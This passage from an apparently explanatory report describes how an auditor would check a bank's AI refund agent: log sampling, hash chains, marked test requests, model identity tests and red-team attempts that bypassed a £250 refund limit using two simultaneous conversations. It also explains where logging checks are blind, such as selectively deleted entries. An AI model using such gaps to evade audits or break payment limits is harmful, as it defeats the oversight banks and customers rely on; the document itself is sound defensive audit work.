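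The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, gives auditors more specific instructions in *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). For example, auditors confirm that a developer has written policies, logs all API activity, signs its model weights and regularly has testers attack its models. They also check a sample of models for evidence that each went through adversarial testing before release.

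The guidelines include a good check for completeness. The auditor gets an inventory of every model that the developer built or changed during the period, then compares it with training logs, code repositories and deployment records. The developer would need to explain any model that appears in the training logs but not in the inventory.

An auditor could complete many of these steps by reading documents, without sending the model any requests. The guidelines' sections on input and output filters call for red-team exercises and measurements but do not specify how many attacks to try or what failure rate is acceptable. The guidelines are also written for developers, so they don't explain how an auditor would test a supplier's refund permissions.

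*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that outside checks of developers went beyond particular models and security certificates, or that anyone was checking whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks. Annual audits in Illinois should check this compliance from 2028, but they will cover only developers.

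### Choosing which records to read

An auditor has to examine logs to find out what the refund agent did over a whole period. Suppose the agent handled 120,000 conversations in six months and paid 20,000 refunds. A computer can compare every refund with the approval records in minutes, but people can't read every conversation, so the auditor needs a sample.

A random sample is good for estimating how often common problems occur but poor at finding rare ones. If 20 of the 20,000 refunds broke the limit, a random sample of 300 would have only a 26% chance of including any of them. A computer search for customers who received more than £250 in 24 hours would find them all, provided the ledger was complete. The auditor should therefore search all the records for known warning signs and use the random sample to look for problems that nobody thought to search for.

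The auditor should also report how many records it sampled and how many there were. In financial audits, an auditor who reports relevant exceptions has to give the sample size and the number of exceptions. The PCAOB's guidance doesn't require the total number of records. Without that total, the bank couldn't tell whether 300 conversations were half of the period's records or 0.25% of them.

Customers' privacy limits what the auditor can read. The supplier could replace each name and account number with the same code every time it appears, so the auditor could still see that three refunds went to one customer. The auditor could read the conversations on the bank's own computers and take away only counts and a few redacted examples. Gomez and colleagues list similar options for sensitive information at developers, such as closed rooms and time-limited access.

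Zero data retention is a bigger obstacle, because the host and the developer keep no text to compare with the supplier's log. The host could instead keep a hash of each request, and the auditor could check the text kept by the supplier against it. The hash should cover a random number as well as the message, since someone could otherwise guess a short message and check the guess against the hash. AWS would have to agree to keep these hashes.

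### Making changes visible

A supplier could edit its log before the auditor arrives, but a hash chain lets the auditor detect the change. The logging software puts a hash of each entry into the next one, so a change to any entry would alter every hash after it. Each night the supplier sends the latest hash to the auditor, who keeps it. If the supplier later rewrites an entry from March, the recalculated chain no longer matches the hashes the auditor received.

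The method also protects privacy, because the auditor doesn't see any conversations until it asks for them. But the chain only protects entries that are already in the log, so it will still look intact if the software never recorded a conversation.

### Testing whether the log is complete

To look for missing entries, the auditor can send its own requests and check whether they appear in the log. Each request contains a harmless mark, such as an invented order number, which the auditor records privately. The auditor sends 300 of these requests from ordinary customer accounts over the six months, then asks for the log and searches for the marks.

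Suppose the software fails to log 1% of requests at random. The chance that all 300 marked requests appear anyway is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, so the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.049 ≈ 95%

If all 300 marks appear, the auditor can be 95% confident that the software loses no more than about 1% of such requests. That could still be 1,200 of the 120,000 conversations. To lower that bound to 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 marked requests. If three of the 300 are missing, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

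The calculation fails if the missing entries aren't random. A supplier that wanted to hide its mistakes could delete only the conversations in which the agent broke a rule. The auditor's marked requests were ordinary and went well, so all 300 would still be in the log. The estimate of missing entries would be close to zero even if every serious failure had been deleted, and using 3,000 marked requests wouldn't fix this.

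A log can omit conversations without anyone being dishonest. If the software writes the log entry only when a conversation ends normally, the log will be missing the conversations that crashed, which are the ones an auditor most wants to see. The auditor can include some marked requests that cause errors or time out, but can't anticipate every reason for an omission.

Records from another company are a better defence. The bank's app records when each conversation started, the bank's ledger lists every payment, and AWS has usage records for billing. The auditor can match these records with the supplier's log one by one, because comparing totals wouldn't reveal 100 missing entries if there were also 100 duplicates. A supplier could still hide a conversation if the bank's app had no record of it either, but it would need access to the bank's systems to keep the conversation out of the app's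 records.

### An illustrative audit of the refund agent

The following audit is an illustration, not an existing standard. The bank hires a lead auditor to examine the refund agent from 1 January to 30 June. The supplier says the agent runs on Claude Fable 5.1 through Bedrock and that no customer receives more than £250 in 24 hours without an employee's approval. The audit covers only these statements, and the auditor marks AWS's filters and Anthropic's classifiers as untested.

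| Claim | Evidence | Who holds it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 is running | Model's answers; supplier's invoices; record of each request | Supplier, AWS; Anthropic for the reference | Compare answers with Anthropic's own service every week; match conversations with requests |
| The limit is present | Live settings, code and list of tools | Supplier and bank | Watch staff open the live settings; trace one large refund through every system |
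| The limit works | Results from a test copy | Supplier and bank, which run the copy together | Try to break the limit, including at the handover between the companies |
| The limit stayed on | History of changes; conversations; payments and approvals | Supplier for changes and conversations; bank for payments and approvals | Check every refund; match the logs; look for marked requests |

Weekly tests of the model give 26 results. If each test has a 5% chance of failing an honest supplier, there is a 74% chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor therefore counts a result as a failure only if its p-value is below 0.2%, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. All 26 tests pass. On ten days that the auditor picks afterwards, every logged conversation also matches a request in AWS's records.

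Several doubts remain. The supplier could have used another model between tests. Anthropic could have changed the model on both services at once. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share weights, so the auditor has only the invoices and the account settings to show which product the supplier bought. Hardware attestation would remove some of these doubts if AWS offered it for this model. A justified conclusion would be:

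> In 26 weekly tests, the supplier's endpoint gave answers consistent with those from Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's own service. On the ten days we checked, every logged conversation used that endpoint. We did not verify the weights or test the endpoint between the weekly tests.

On 15 March, the auditor checks that the limit is in place by watching a supplier employee open the live settings, because a screenshot could come from another system. The auditor then picks a £600 refund from the bank's ledger and traces it back through the approval, the supplier's software and the customer's message. The bank's list of permissions shows only one tool that lets the agent start a payment. The inspection covers one day, and the auditor could have missed a payment route that neither company listed.

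> On 15 March, the supplier's live software checked each customer's refund total for the previous 24 hours and sent larger totals to the bank for approval. We found one tool that the agent could use to start a payment.

In April, testers try 3,000 times to exceed the limit within a single conversation and fail each time. They then try 200 times with two conversations open at once, and 12 attempts succeed because of the delay in the ledger. The bank fixes the problem on 4 May by moving the limit into its own payment system, which sets aside the amount before it pays. The testers repeat the attack 300 times without success. They could still have missed a method that a determined fraudster would find, and the test copy may differ from the live system.

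> The limit held in all 3,000 attempts within one conversation, so the failure rate for similar attempts is probably below 0.1%. It failed in 12 of 200 attempts that used two conversations. After the bank's correction on 4 May, it held in all 300 two-conversation attempts, so the failure rate for attempts of this kind is now probably below 1%.

To check whether the limit stayed on, the auditor searches all 20,000 refunds and finds seven customers who received more than £250 in 24 hours without approval. All seven cases happened before 4 May, and each involved two refunds within a minute. After that date there are no such cases, and the bank's system refused 140 refunds, which is good evidence that the limit was running and blocking refunds. The change history shows no other alteration to the limit.

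All 300 marked requests appear in the supplier's log. But when the auditor compares the log with the bank app's records, 60 conversations are missing from the log. They make up only 0.05% of the total, so the marked requests had little chance of revealing the gap. None of the 60 led to a payment, but the bank's app recorded only their times, so nobody can tell what the agent wrote to those customers.

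> From 4 May to 30 June, the bank's ledger shows no customer who received more than £250 in 24 hours without a recorded approval, compared with seven from 1 January to 3 May. We could not review 60 conversations that were missing from the supplier's log.

Each company should read a draft of the report before the lead auditor signs it. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. The supplier might reasonably point out that its software worked as agreed and that the delay was in the bank's ledger, but it should not be able to have the seven cases removed from the report.

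### What ends the audit's validity

The findings about January to June remain true of those months, but the bank can rely on them in July only while the tested system stays the same. The report should therefore list the events after which each finding no longer applies, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Event | What lapses | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, or a failed identity test | The finding about the model; the 3,000 attempts, as evidence about how the agent responds | Identity tests with a new reference; attempts within a conversation |
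| New instructions or sampling settings | The 3,000 attempts, for the same reason | A smaller set of attempts, then the full set if results change |
| New tool or permission | The findings that the limit is present and works | Inspection of the tools; all attempts that could use the new one |
| Change to the bank's payment system | The findings that the limit is present and works | Tests of the handover, including two conversations at once |
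| Move to another host | The finding about the model | Identity tests; matching of requests |

Some evidence remains valid after a model update. The 300 attempts with two conversations still count, because the bank's own payment system has enforced the limit since 4 May.

Gomez and colleagues likewise expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, findings about logging and access controls more slowly, and findings about governance slowest. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a bank that always moved to the newest model would replace its model about three times between annual audits, making the findings about the earlier model out of date. The audit report also needs an expiry date in case nobody notices a change.

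### The contract terms it needs

The auditor can do this work only if the companies have agreed to it in advance. Some evidence, such as nightly hashes and weekly identity tests, can't be collected after the period ends.

| Agreement | Terms the audit needs | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bank and supplier | Access to live settings, code and change history; a shared test copy; one reference number for each conversation in both firms' logs; nightly hashes; logs kept until the audit ends; notice of changes | The auditor can check payments in the bank's ledger but can't say why a control failed |
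| Supplier and AWS | Permission to test; usage records sent directly to the auditor; notice of changes to the model or filters | The auditor can't confirm that the bank's conversations reached the tested endpoint |
| Supplier and Anthropic | Permission to use Anthropic's own service as a reference; notice of new versions; a statement about which classifiers run on Bedrock | The finding about the model is weaker, and the classifiers remain untested |
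| Bank and lead auditor | Freedom to choose the tests; the right to question other auditors; a duty to withdraw findings that lapse | The bank should hire another auditor |

The supplier should also have to pass the bank's terms on to any new subcontractor. Otherwise, moving to another host could end the auditor's access and invalidate the finding about the model.

If the supplier can't get these terms from AWS or Anthropic, several banks could request them together, as European banks do in pooled audits, or the auditor could accept AWS's SOC 2 report for the controls it covers. Without either, the lead auditor would have to qualify the finding about the model. The findings about the refund limit would be affected much less, because the bank and its supplier hold almost all the evidence for them.
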